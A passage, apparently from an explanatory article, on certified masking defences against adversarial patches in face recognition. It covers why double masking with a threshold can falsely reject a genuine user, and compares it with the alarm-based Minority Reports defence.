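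The practical obstacle is false rejections. When the system chooses among many names, different masks tend to cause different mistakes, which often change again under a second mask, so step 3 discards them. When the system uses a threshold, every failure to recognize Anna gives the same answer, "no match". Suppose that covering one of her eyes lowers the similarity below the threshold. A second mask usually hides even more of her face, so the answer stays "no match" under every second mask, and step 3 returns it. The system would then reject Anna although nobody attacked it. A laxer threshold would reduce such errors but let in more impostors. Better occlusion training would reduce them without that drawback, but no published test seems to show whether it can reduce them enough.

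A weaker guarantee might be enough for a locked door. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, guarantees only an alarm when a patch would otherwise change the answer. This is easier to prove, and in Xiang and colleagues' comparison it reached a certified share of up to 74.3% on ImageNet. Its advantage over double masking disappeared when they tuned it to be as accurate on clean pictures. An attacker can always trigger the alarm, so the defence suits a door that then stays locked, but not a surveillance system that would ignore such pictures.
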